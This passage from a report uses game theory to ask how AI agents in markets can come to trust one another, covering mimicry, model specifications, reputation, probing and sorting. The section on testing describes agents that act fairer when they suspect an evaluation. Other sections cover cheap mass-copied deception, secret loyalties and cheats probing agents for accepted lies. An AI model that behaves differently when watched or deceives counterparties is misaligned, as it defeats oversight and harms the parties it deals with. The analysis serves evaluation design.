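This means cheats never disappear. Once more than 80% of sellers are trustworthy, buyers stop checking, and a seller who keeps the money earns 10 where an honest one earns 8. The honest share then falls until checking is worthwhile again. If fewer than 20% of sellers start out honest, nobody checks and buyers trust only by mistake. Honest sellers then have no advantage, and they slowly die out because they pass up the gain from cheating those buyers. In *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, Güth and Kliemt (2004)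 found these two stable states when detection is costly or unreliable, but still good enough and cheap enough for someone to use. Either nobody is trustworthy, or the population is a mixture, which it can reach only if it starts with enough trustworthy members.

They applied this to the auction site eBay. They argued that its founders were lucky that enough early users were honest. They took online traders' carelessness as a sign that most assumed others were honest and did not check, so they expected fraud to rise. eBay's ratings gave some protection, but a trader with a bad record could come back under a new identity.

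In these versions the buyer decides each time whether checking is worth the money. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) instead treats the ability to check as an inherited trait, so selection acts on it too. With the numbers above, the only equilibrium with a mixture of types has 80% of the population trustworthy and a third of the population able to tell who is. The population circles this point without settling there. Honesty spreads while many can detect cheats, but then detection is no longer worth the money, cheats return, and detection becomes worthwhile again. A market of AI agents could plausibly go through similar cycles if companies added verification tools after a wave of fraud and dropped them to save money in quieter years.

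The cost of detecting a seller's type may depend on the mix of types in the population. *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness* (Güth, Kliemt and Napel, 2006) suggests that people talk about whichever type is rare, which makes it cheaper or easier to detect. When both types are common, detection is harder and may cost too much, even though knowing the seller's type is worth the most when the mix is even.

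### Mimics

All of these models assume that when an agent sees another's preference, that preference is real. Samuelson regards this as the main difficulty with the approach. If a visible preference other than self-interest earns its holder better treatment, an agent could do better still by displaying that preference while being self-interested. Selection would favour such mimics, and once signals can evolve separately from preferences, he writes, "all bets are off". He credits the point to Robson's paper on the secret handshake.

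A mimic can exploit the handshake by giving it and then defecting. In a population that is half conditional cooperators and half defectors, a cooperator averages 2, while a mimic earns 5 against each cooperator and 1 against each defector, for an average of 3. As mimics spread, cooperators can no longer use the handshake to recognise each other. A new handshake could let cooperation spread again, but it would also attract mimics.

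In Frank's account, a blush is hard to fake. Robson and Samuelson (2011), quoted in Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), replied that such signals also evolve, and that mimicry is common among animals and people. They argued that the approach would remain incomplete until one model covered the evolution of preferences, signals about them and reactions to those signals.

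### When deception evolves too

Heller and Mohlin took a first step towards such a model. Each agent has a utility function, which may again be anything, and a level of cognitive sophistication. The lowest level carries no fitness penalty, and the penalty grows with each higher level. When two agents at different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower.

In this model, a successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then does what is best by its own preferences, given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the two agents are at the same level, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

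Even with deception on this scale, Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, just as with full visibility. Agents at the same level always recognise each other, so if equally skilled deceivers treat each other badly, some of them can use a secret handshake to cooperate among themselves.

However, efficiency is no longer enough for stability, because becoming a deceiver must also be unprofitable. Each level above the lowest has a cost and a probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio of cost to probability among these levels. In games where players can punish a deviation, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the most a player could gain by deviating is less than this effective cost.

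In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose the second level costs 0.5 and deceives the naive 20% of the time, while the third costs 1.2 and succeeds half the time. The ratios of cost to success rate are 2.5 and 2.4, both above 2, so cooperation is stable and every agent stays at the lowest level. If the cost of the third level falls to 0.9, its ratio drops to 1.8. A deceiver at that level earns 5 half the time and 3 otherwise, which averages 4, or 3.1 after its costs, so it can enter a population of cooperators who earn 3. Mutual defection is not stable either, because it is inefficient, so the game has no stable state.

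When the efficient outcome is already a Nash equilibrium of the material game, no agent gains by deviating from it alone, and it is stable however easy deception becomes. This is true of two agents that only need to agree on a file format, but not of a sale where the buyer pays in advance, because the seller can gain by keeping the money and not delivering.

The model still relies on visible preferences, because it assumes that equals see through each other perfectly. Heller and Mohlin stress that much depends on what agents observe when nobody is deceiving anyone. If equals could not see each other's preferences at all, the handshake among them would fail, and mutual defection could hold as it does when p = 0. Heller and Mohlin also assume that an agent who is good at deceiving is equally good at detecting deception, which they describe as a simplification.

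For AI agents, the cost of deception may be the weaker of the condition's two safeguards. In the model, each deceiver bears this cost. A company that develops a deceptive agent once and runs a million copies spreads the expense over all their dealings, so the cost per deal could be close to zero even if development was expensive. Cooperation would then require the probability of successful deception to be very low too.

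## How counterparts can tell what an AI agent will do

The models in the previous section represent what a counterparty knows with one number, p, the probability that it sees the other side's preferences. In a real market, a counterparty would have to infer an agent's disposition from published documents and the agent's identity, record and answers to tests. These sources vary in reliability, and it also matters whether they reveal only how generous an agent is on average or also when it is generous.

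Suppose two retailers' agents each pay 90% of refund claims, and one claim in ten is false. One agent pays honest and false claims at the same rate, while the other uses customers' purchase histories to identify and refuse most of the false ones.

| | Honest claims paid | False claims paid | All claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does not check | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agent that checks histories | 99% | 9% | 90% |

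Suppose also that a false claim costs a cheat $10 of trouble and brings in $40 if the agent pays. A cheat who knows only each agent's overall payment rate expects to collect $36 per claim from either one, so both seem worth cheating. A cheat who knows how each agent treats false claims expects only $3.60 from the agent that checks, and leaves it alone. Honest shoppers with the same knowledge prefer that agent because it pays 99% of their claims. An agent known only for its average generosity therefore attracts both people who would reciprocate and people who would exploit it, while one known to be generous unless cheated attracts honest customers and deters cheats.

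### Published specifications

A model specification is a document that describes how a developer intends its models to behave. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published one so far, according to *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's article for the research organisation GovAI.

OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid things like contributing to catastrophic harm or breaking the law. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), defaults on tone can shift with the context, but defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only with an explicit instruction.

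On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. However, controlling an action's side effects, which often fall on outsiders such as counterparties, used to be a hard rule and is now a principle that users can explicitly override. This may make little difference in practice.

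*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected, so a counterparty has some reason to expect decent treatment. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and developers direct the model's work within OpenAI's limits. An agent can therefore follow the Model Spec and still bargain hard for its deployer.

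OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This may well improve their behaviour, but it makes the document less useful for predicting it, because a counterparty can look up a rule in advance but can only guess what a model will consider careful.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) covers counterparties more directly. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat an agent with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial. This published disposition is conditional, but it concerns courtesy and trust rather than money, so a supplier's agent that can expect truthful answers from Claude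 still can't expect a better price.

Operators, Anthropic's term for the companies that deploy Claude, can restrict what Claude does without giving a reason. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells its customer-service agent not to discuss the weather. An instruction to demand a receipt with every refund claim would easily pass the same test.

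Operators usually give such instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives along with the user's messages. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that companies generally keep these prompts hidden. Two retailers could run the same model under the same specification with very different refund policies, and a shopper could not tell from the specification which policy each retailer's agent follows. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised transparency about system messages in its own products but only encouraged outside developers to offer it.

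Changing an agent's prompt can also change its behaviour suddenly. Chan writes that in July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments.

Chan suggests that deployers could publish their own specifications, which might be more useful than the developers' because they could cover particular kinds of work. Chan also discusses hardware-signed attestation, in which the machine running the model proves that the prompt in use matches the published one, though this might reduce performance. With both, a retailer could commit to paying a customer's first claim immediately and asking for evidence only after a false claim, and any shopper's agent could check that this policy was in force.

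### How closely models follow their specifications

An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models from six developers and used other language models to score the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%.

OpenAI's own tests of later models, reported in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), used 596 short conversations, each testing one clause of the Model Spec. A grading model scored every response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

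This does not mean GPT-5.4 Thinking would let a counterparty down in 13% of its dealings, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. A supplier would learn almost nothing about how the model bargains from a failure there. The tests also use simple everyday requests rather than tricks, and leave out agentic settings, where a model might settle claims or place orders.

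OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. It usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead, training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Chan warns that pressure to show good results could also lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. A developer that had built a secret loyalty into its model would be unlikely to disclose it in a published specification.

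Anthropic says on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. A counterparty therefore needs to know which model it is dealing with before relying on a specification.

### Agent cards and writing style

The Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card". In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) note that the card includes the agent's identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements, but that this kind of disclosure does not yet certify any constraint on how the agent behaves.

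The card is useful mainly because a counterparty that knows the agent's provider and version can look up specifications, test results and complaints. This fails if the deployer gives a false version, or if the deployer has changed the agent's behaviour with a prompt or with fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

If an agent does not disclose its model, its writing may reveal it. Ao and Wu cite studies by McGovern and colleagues (2025) and Lu and colleagues (2026) that found persistent stylistic fingerprints in the output of different AI systems. Identification by style is imperfect, and even when correct it reveals only the underlying model, not whether the company changed its defaults. Suppose a buyer's agent recognises the seller's model correctly 90% of the time, and 70% of companies using that model keep its generous defaults. The buyer's agent will then both identify the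 model correctly and face the generous defaults only 63% of the time. A deployer could probably lower this figure by having its agent write in a different style.

### Reading the other agent's code

Software agents could in principle inspect one another's code and learn far more from it than from a name. Hadfield and Koh recount that Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this allows cooperation even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

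This works like the secret handshake, except that a mimic cannot pass the test and then defect, because any program that passes is the same program, with the same condition for cooperating.

Comparing program texts is fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by one space would defect on each other. Ao and Wu describe later work by Cooper and colleagues (2025) in which programs simulate each other instead.

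Reading a language model's code doesn't help much, because nobody fully understands how its hundreds of billions of parameters produce its behaviour. Comparison and simulation could still work, because they don't require understanding the model. But to let a counterparty simulate its agent, a company would have to provide access to a working copy, including the hidden prompt, and a dishonest counterparty could use that copy to practise cheating the agent.

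### Reputation

A record of past dealings shows how an agent has behaved, whatever its prompt, but a short record establishes little. After 60 fair deals and no unfair ones, a counterparty can be about 95% confident that the agent cheats in fewer than 5% of deals. To be equally confident that the agent cheats in fewer than 1%, it would need about 300 fair deals and no unfair ones. Most customers don't deal with one company that often, so they have to rely on ratings and other shared histories.

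Shared histories are misleading when an agent's name or disposition changes without the other. As on eBay, an agent can escape a bad record by taking a new identity, which takes almost no money or effort for software. A company can also replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and five-star rating.

A rating site could start a new record for each version, but the records might never get long enough to be useful. If a company updated its agent every month and received 50 ratings between updates, no version would ever reach 60. Rating the deployer may work better. An established retailer cannot easily change its name, and it would have a reason to test a new version before risking its reputation on it. Customers would still have to trust the retailer's judgment for the first weeks after each update.

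Chan similarly notes that outsiders often cannot tell from a single incident whether a violation is an isolated fault or a sign of a more systemic problem. A developer's overall record would help them decide. The distinction matters more for AI agents than for human staff, because a fault in one copy of an agent is probably present in every copy.

Ordinary ratings also fail to separate average generosity from conditional generosity. Cheats may give high ratings to an agent that pays them, while an agent that rejects false claims will get complaints from the people who made them. The two retailers at the start of this section would both show 90% of claims paid. A history reveals the difference only if it records what both sides did, such as whether the customer returned the coat unworn and whether the agent paid.

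### Probing

A counterparty can also test an agent directly, and AI agents are unusually easy to test. If an agent keeps no memory between conversations, a tester can put the same case to it hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. The results apply to every copy with the same model and instructions.

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose using economic games to tell what an AI agent will do. In earlier work with Amit Dhanda, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas and games about trust and the division of money. They ran fifty sessions of eighteen scenarios each, with varying payoffs, and used the strategy method, in which a player states what it would do after each move the other side might make.

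This method can reveal directly whether an agent is a conditional cooperator. If it would cooperate even after a defection, anyone can exploit it.

GPT-4o was highly cooperative and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. The estimated strength of its dislike of coming out ahead of the other player was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns in other leading models of the time and called them "nice but naïve".

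They also found that telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour only modestly. A counterparty may therefore be able to learn something about an agent from tests of its model, even without seeing its prompt. However, a specific order such as "refuse any claim without a receipt" restricts a model more than a general instruction to be selfish, so hidden prompts probably still affect behaviour considerably. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples had a much larger effect and produced clearly distinct types of agent. Chen and colleagues propose that any certificate should cover one combination of model version, system prompt, tools and field of use, and expire or require a new test if any of these changes.

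Probing also assumes that the agent has a stable disposition to find. Hadfield and Koh are wary of this assumption and cite research that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences. Chen and colleagues did find consistent behaviour across stakes and wordings, but only in the games they tested.

Cheats can also test an agent to find a lie it will accept. If 2% of made-up stories would get past a refund agent, a cheat who tries 100 different stories has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it on every copy of the agent. A human clerk would get suspicious long before the hundredth story. A deployer can limit this by tracking claims across conversations, but that also makes it harder for honest counterparties to test the agent.

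### When the agent suspects a test

A test is informative only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2026, evaluators found that models often suspect they are being tested. Chan notes that as models become more aware of their situation, evaluators may find it harder to bring out the behaviour they want to measure.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested biases the test only if the agent is suspicious more often in tests than in real deals, and behaves differently when it is. Suppose an agent treats the other side fairly 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 90% of tests, the tester will see fair treatment about 92% of the time. If it also suspects a test in 80% of real deals, it will be fair in 88% of them, which is close to the test result. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real deals, it will be fair in about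 64% of them, so the test greatly overstates its fairness. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

An agent can also look less generous in a test than it is. A series of nearly identical refund claims looks like fraud, so an agent that is generous unless cheated may become guarded with the person testing it.

Chen and colleagues suggest drawing each test from a very large range of payoffs, descriptions and settings, so that a company cannot train its agent to recognise them. They would treat test detection as emissions law treats defeat devices, which reduce a car's pollution only during inspections. They add that testers can catch an agent that plays fair in every game it recognises, because its choices do not respond to the payoffs. This method would miss an agent that recognised the test and imitated a conditional cooperator well.

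OpenAI has tried to deal with the problem through the Model Spec. Mowshowitz quotes a hard rule in the October version that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being an evaluation. If models always followed this rule, their suspicions of being tested would matter much less. But the same suspicions could distort a test of whether they follow it.

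A small real purchase avoids much of this difficulty, because the seller's agent has no test to detect. For example, a buyer's agent can place a $20 order before a $2,000 one. But fair treatment on the first order is only weak evidence about the second, because the seller would gain a hundred times as much by keeping the money.

### Who has a reason to find out

Expensive ways of learning what an agent will do, such as probing and trial purchases, are likely to inform cheats better than honest customers, because cheats usually have more reason to pay for them. A shopper with one genuine $40 claim would not spend $10 to learn how likely the agent is to pay it. A cheat planning 200 false claims could spend $1,000 on testing and still come out well ahead if the tests revealed a story the agent accepted.

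Customers can check a published and attested refund policy with almost no effort, so honest customers learn about it too. A deployer has good reason to publish both figures if its agent pays 99% of honest claims and 9% of false ones, but it would do better to withhold the second figure if its agent pays 90% of both.

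## Random matching, sorting and partner choice

Under random matching, a generous agent that nobody can recognise does worse than a guarded one, because guarded agents receive its help as often as generous ones do. Generous agents do better if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. More of their help then goes to agents that return it, even though none of them can tell which type it has met.

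The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency. It is the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector's partner is a cooperator. Under random matching the two probabilities are equal and σ is 0. If players meet only their own type, σ is 1. Bergstrom uses such an index in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* to study players who are hard-wired to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

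### How much sorting cooperation needs

Let x be the share of cooperators. Suppose each agent meets its own type for certain with probability σ, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − σ)x. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are

cooperators: 3σ + 3(1 − σ)x

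defectors: 1 + 4(1 − σ)x

and the cooperators are ahead by 3σ − 1 − (1 − σ)x.

When cooperators are rare, x is close to 0 and they earn more than defectors if σ is above 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to 1 and cooperators earn more only if σ is above 1/2. Cooperators need more sorting to keep defectors out than to spread among them, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector. If σ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a mixture of the two types. With σ = 0.4, for example, a third of the agents cooperate and both types earn 1.8.

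### Where sorting comes from

In a working-paper version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculated σ for several kinds of society. If couples form at random and each child copies one parent at random, σ is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings. If young men learn how to behave in a hunting team at home and some then move to another community, σ is the share who stay.

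Their example of business partners is the closest to AI agents. Each school teaches its own business values, and a graduate goes into partnership with a former schoolmate with probability σ, or otherwise with a random graduate from any school. Copies of one AI model are like schoolmates because they had the same training. Suppose each of many trading platforms supplies one model to both its buyers and its sellers. If 40% of an agent's deals are with other users of its platform and the rest are with random agents, σ is 0.4. A platform that introduced a cooperative model among defecting ones could do better than its rivals, even if outsiders could not identify the model.

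Under random matching, a model's popularity does not raise σ. If one model handles 60% of all deals, its copies often meet each other, but every other model meets them just as often, so σ is still 0.

Sorting by platform also does not protect against a change that a single user makes. If one seller on a cooperative platform secretly instructs its copy to defect, the copy still meets mostly cooperators and earns 5 from each of them, while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. The relevant σ is therefore high for a new disposition that comes with the model and close to zero for one that a deployer adds in a private prompt.

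### Homo moralis

Bergstrom's cooperators and defectors have fixed strategies. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences selection favours when almost any preference is possible and nobody can see anyone else's. They found that it favours agents who maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − σ)·π(x, y) + σ·π(x, x).

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is the other side's, and π is the material payoff. The first term is what the agent earns when the other side plays y, and the second is what it would earn if the other side also played x. Alger and Weibull compare maximizing the second term to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow, and they call such an agent *Homo moralis*. An agent with σ = 0 is purely self-interested, while one with σ = 1 ignores what the other side is doing and chooses the strategy that would be best if both sides chose it.

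The formula works because it is also the average payoff of a rare newcomer. A newcomer that plays x meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and earns π(x, y), and it meets another newcomer with probability σ and earns π(x, x). Homo moralis residents already play the strategy that maximizes this average, so a newcomer that plays anything else earns less than they do.

If a strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a probability of cooperating, Alger and Weibull's solution gives a probability of (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ) when σ is between 1/4 and 2/3. The table compares this probability with the share of cooperators when each agent must either always cooperate or always defect.

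| σ | Share of hard-wired cooperators | Homo moralis's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

The thresholds differ because the first cooperator in a pair adds more to the pair's total payoff than the second. Two defectors earn a total of 2, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two cooperators earn 6. Agents that cooperate occasionally can therefore enter a population of defectors when σ is above 1/4, and agents that defect occasionally can enter a population of cooperators when σ is below 2/3.

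In the effort game from the earlier sections, Homo moralis behaves like an altruist whose concern for the other side, α, equals σ. It therefore cares about the other side both when efforts are complements (m = 0.5) and when they are substitutes (m = −0.5). When preferences are also visible, a condition in Alger and Weibull's 2018 survey combines the effects of sorting and commitment.

| Stable concern for the other side (α) | m = 0.5 | m = −0.5 |
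|---|---|---|
| Random matching, preferences visible | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| σ = 1/3, preferences hidden | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| σ = 1/3, preferences visible | 0.66 | 0.07 |

When m = 0.5, a σ of 1/3 produces exactly as much concern as full visibility. When m = −0.5, visible preferences lead to spite and agents earn 0.156 each, while sorting among agents with hidden preferences leads to concern and they earn 0.164 each.

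### Conditions and objections

The theorem requires a very large population and a σ that the agents cannot influence. It also assumes that Homo moralis has a single best reply to its own behaviour, and it does not cover newcomers that act exactly as the residents do. The two sides must have the same options and payoffs, or each agent must be equally likely to take either role. A model that buys in half its deals and sells in the rest meets this last condition, but a refund agent that only works for retailers does not.

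An agent may also have a different σ in each kind of dealing. Alger and Weibull's working paper predicts that the same person will be fairly moral within the family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. By the same reasoning, selection could favour an AI agent that cooperates on its own platform and is guarded elsewhere, provided it can tell where it is. (A later section discusses training models to have Homo moralis preferences.)

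*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem as published. In its game, Homo moralis residents earn 3.75, while a newcomer earns about 3.751 by choosing at random between slightly more and slightly less effort than theirs. The theorem holds if such newcomers are excluded.

They also found a more serious problem in games where the two sides do better by acting differently from each other. Suppose two agents search for the same software bug, and each earns four times the greater of their efforts, minus the square of its own. With σ = 1/2, Homo moralis residents choose efforts at random between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33 on average. Newcomers that choose 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability earn 4.75. When two newcomers meet, half the time one works hard and the other does very little, which divides the job efficiently. Homo moralis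 misses this because it imagines a partner making the same effort as it does. Akdeniz and colleagues show that ordinary altruists with α = σ are more stable in such cases. Plain concern for the other side may therefore be the better design for AI agents that often need to divide up work.

Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, found that the main result fails if σ evolves rather than staying fixed. Inefficient behaviour is then unstable, and so is any behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that neither universal defection nor universal cooperation is stable. In markets for AI agents, σ is unlikely to stay fixed, because companies can choose whom their agents deal with.

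### Choosing partners

In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) let preferences decide both who pairs with whom and how each pair behaves. An outcome is stable in their model if every pair keeps to its agreement willingly and no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. They then compare what each type earns on average.

In one of their games, a pair earns the most, 10 in total, when one agent takes a role that pays 2 and the other takes a role that pays 8. If both insist on the better role, they get 3 each. Four types of agent fare differently in this game:

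- Self-interested agents always insist on the better role, so two of them earn 3 each.
- Agents that care only about the pair's total do not mind how it is divided, so they may accept 2 while their partners take 8.
- "Morally constrained selfish" agents value their own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible. Two of them can take turns and average 5, so they won't settle for always getting 2.
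- "Parochial efficient" agents value the pair's total, but only when the partner is of their own type. They also average 5.

When types are visible, the last two never earn less on average than a competing type, in any game and at any mix of types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that care only about the total payoff do as well as these two, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total and divides it evenly. These altruists (τ = 1) died out under random matching at the start of the report, but they survive here because two altruists matched with defectors would rather pair with each other.

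When types are hidden, agents see only public labels that give the odds of each type. A morally constrained agent in a bad role may stay there because a new partner could be an exploiter. In another of Wang and Wu's games, such an agent earns 2 in its current role and expects 1 + 2q from leaving, where q is its own type's share of the agents with its label. It stays if q is below one half, and its type can fall behind. A parochial agent does not value a deal with another type, so it will leave for any chance of meeting its own. The parochial type therefore keeps its advantage even when preferences are hidden.

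An AI agent could have parochial preferences if its developer trained it to value only deals with copies of itself. But Wang and Wu assume that agents can search for partners at no cost and that everyone finds one. A new model with few copies might find too little business among them, and a retailer's agent has to serve human shoppers. Parochial agents are more plausible in trade between companies, where they would also shut out newcomers with better products. (The next section considers agents that refuse to deal with others that have made no commitment to cooperate.)

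Labelling errors can also limit what partner choice achieves. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, discusses voluntary matching in which signals of type are informative but imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors carry a "cooperative" label, and agents deal only with others that have the same label. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 82% of the time and a defector meets one 18% of the time, a difference of 64 percentage points. If only 1% cooperate, most agents labelled cooperative are defectors, and the difference falls to about 7 percentage points.

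It is also 0.07 when 99% cooperate. Most agents labelled uncooperative are then mislabelled cooperators, so the defectors among them have many cooperators to exploit. With the usual payoffs, cooperators increase their share only while they make up between about 8% and 85% of the population. A certificate for cooperative AI agents might therefore fail to start cooperation, but sustain a lot of it once enough agents were cooperative.

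### Small populations

In a small population, a lone newcomer cannot meet its own type, while residents usually meet each other. This makes σ slightly negative, at −1/(N − 1) for N agents.

The newcomer can then gain an advantage by harming its partner, because selection depends on how its payoff compares with the residents' average. Each dollar the partner loses lowers that average by 1/(N − 1) dollars, so the newcomer comes out ahead if the partner's loss is more than N − 1 times what the newcomer gives up to cause it.

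Alger and Weibull's survey describes a bargaining model by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler. Suppose one player proposes either to split $20 evenly or to keep $18, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. Each player takes each role once. Self-interested players accept $2, so everyone proposes the uneven split and earns $20 over the two rounds. Now suppose one player rejects unfair offers, but nobody can tell who it is. In a population of six, this player loses $2 by rejecting the offer and earns $18, while the others lose an average of $3.60 each and earn $16.40. In a population of 20, the others average $19.05, so the player who rejects unfair offers earns less than they do.

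Something similar could happen when a few large companies' AI agents deal with one another. Suppose four delivery firms' agents trade spare truck space, and one agent refuses a trade that would earn its own firm $100 and a rival $400. Its firm loses $100, but the three rivals lose an average of $133 each, so the firm gains ground relative to their average. With six firms, the rivals' average loss would be only $80, and the refusing firm would lose ground. This kind of spite helps a firm only if relative success matters, for example because investors move their money to whichever firm is doing best. A firm that only needs to cover its costs simply loses $100. Refund agents have less opportunity for spite because they deal with customers rather than rival retailers.

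### Exploiters who look for generous agents

Customers can sort themselves in a way that hurts generous agents. This could happen, for example, if 100 of 1,000 customers are exploiters and the exploiters are twice as likely as honest customers to choose a generous retailer over a guarded one.

| | Generous retailer | Guarded retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 360 | 540 |
| Exploiters | 80 | 20 |
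| Exploiters' share | 18% | 4% |

Exploiters are 10% of all customers but about 18% of those the generous agent meets. The generous agent meets an honest customer 82% of the time and the guarded agent 96% of the time, so the difference that corresponds to σ is about −0.15. In the refund example at the start of the report, a rise in false claims from 10% to 18% would increase the trusting agent's monthly loss from $400 to $720. (A later section works out how many exploiters a generous firm can afford.)

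Insurers call a related problem adverse selection, in which the most generous policy attracts the customers who cost the most. In 1995, Harvard University stopped paying extra towards its most generous employee health plan. David Cutler and Sarah Reber found that younger and healthier employees left the plan and its premium rose. The university soon dropped the plan. This sorting does not always appear, though. In 2000, Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié found that young French drivers with fuller insurance did not have more accidents than those with basic cover.

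Employees who need more medical care are not exploiters, so these studies are only a rough guide to refunds. Cheats may sort themselves more strongly than employees do, because a store's leniency is the main reason they choose it. AI shopping agents could make this worse by testing hundreds of stores with almost no effort.

Honest customers also like generous treatment, so the exploiters' share rises only if leniency attracts exploiters more strongly than it attracts honest customers. The history-checking agent from the previous section could reverse the sorting. If honest customers were twice as likely as exploiters to choose its store, exploiters would make up only about 5% of its customers.

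## When a visible commitment to cooperate is exploited

Exploiters seek out a generous agent because they can count on it to cooperate. Conditional cooperators value an agent that cannot defect for the same reason. Ao and Wu study both effects in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, people choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect as its user prefers. The moral AI starts cooperation among people who would otherwise defect, but it also makes those people rarer, until nobody uses it.

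Selection in this model acts on the preferences of the human users. The AIs receive no payoffs and do not compete with one another directly. The number of people who use each kind of AI depends on how many have a reason to choose it.

### The model

People meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators like those in the earlier sections, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Nobody can see another person's type, but everyone knows how common each type is. Each person picks an AI, sees which AI the other person picked, and then plays through their own.

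Suppose first that there are no AIs. If the other side cooperates with probability q, a conditional cooperator values cooperating at 6q and defecting at 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better only when q is above 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so cooperation is possible only if conditional cooperators make up at least half the population. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1, so selection does not change the two types' shares.

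The constrained AI lowers this threshold. Conditional cooperators who meet someone using it know the AI will cooperate, so they cooperate too. The first person to adopt it gets 6 from mutual cooperation with each conditional cooperator and 0 from each selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the adopter gets 6x on average, compared with the 1 that everyone gets from mutual defection. Adoption therefore begins once x is above 1/6.

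Some conditional cooperators keep the unconstrained AI. They still cooperate with adopters, but they can defect on everyone else, which protects them from selfish people. Each new adopter leaves fewer unconstrained conditional cooperators whose cooperation the next adopter can gain. Adoption stops when one in six unconstrained users is a conditional cooperator. If conditional cooperators are 40% of the population, 70% of them adopt the constrained AI, which is 28% of the population.

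| At a 40% share | Payoff from each meeting | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, constrained AI | 3 from the 40% who cooperate, 0 from the rest | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator, unconstrained AI | 3 from the 28% who adopted, 1 from the rest | 1.56 |
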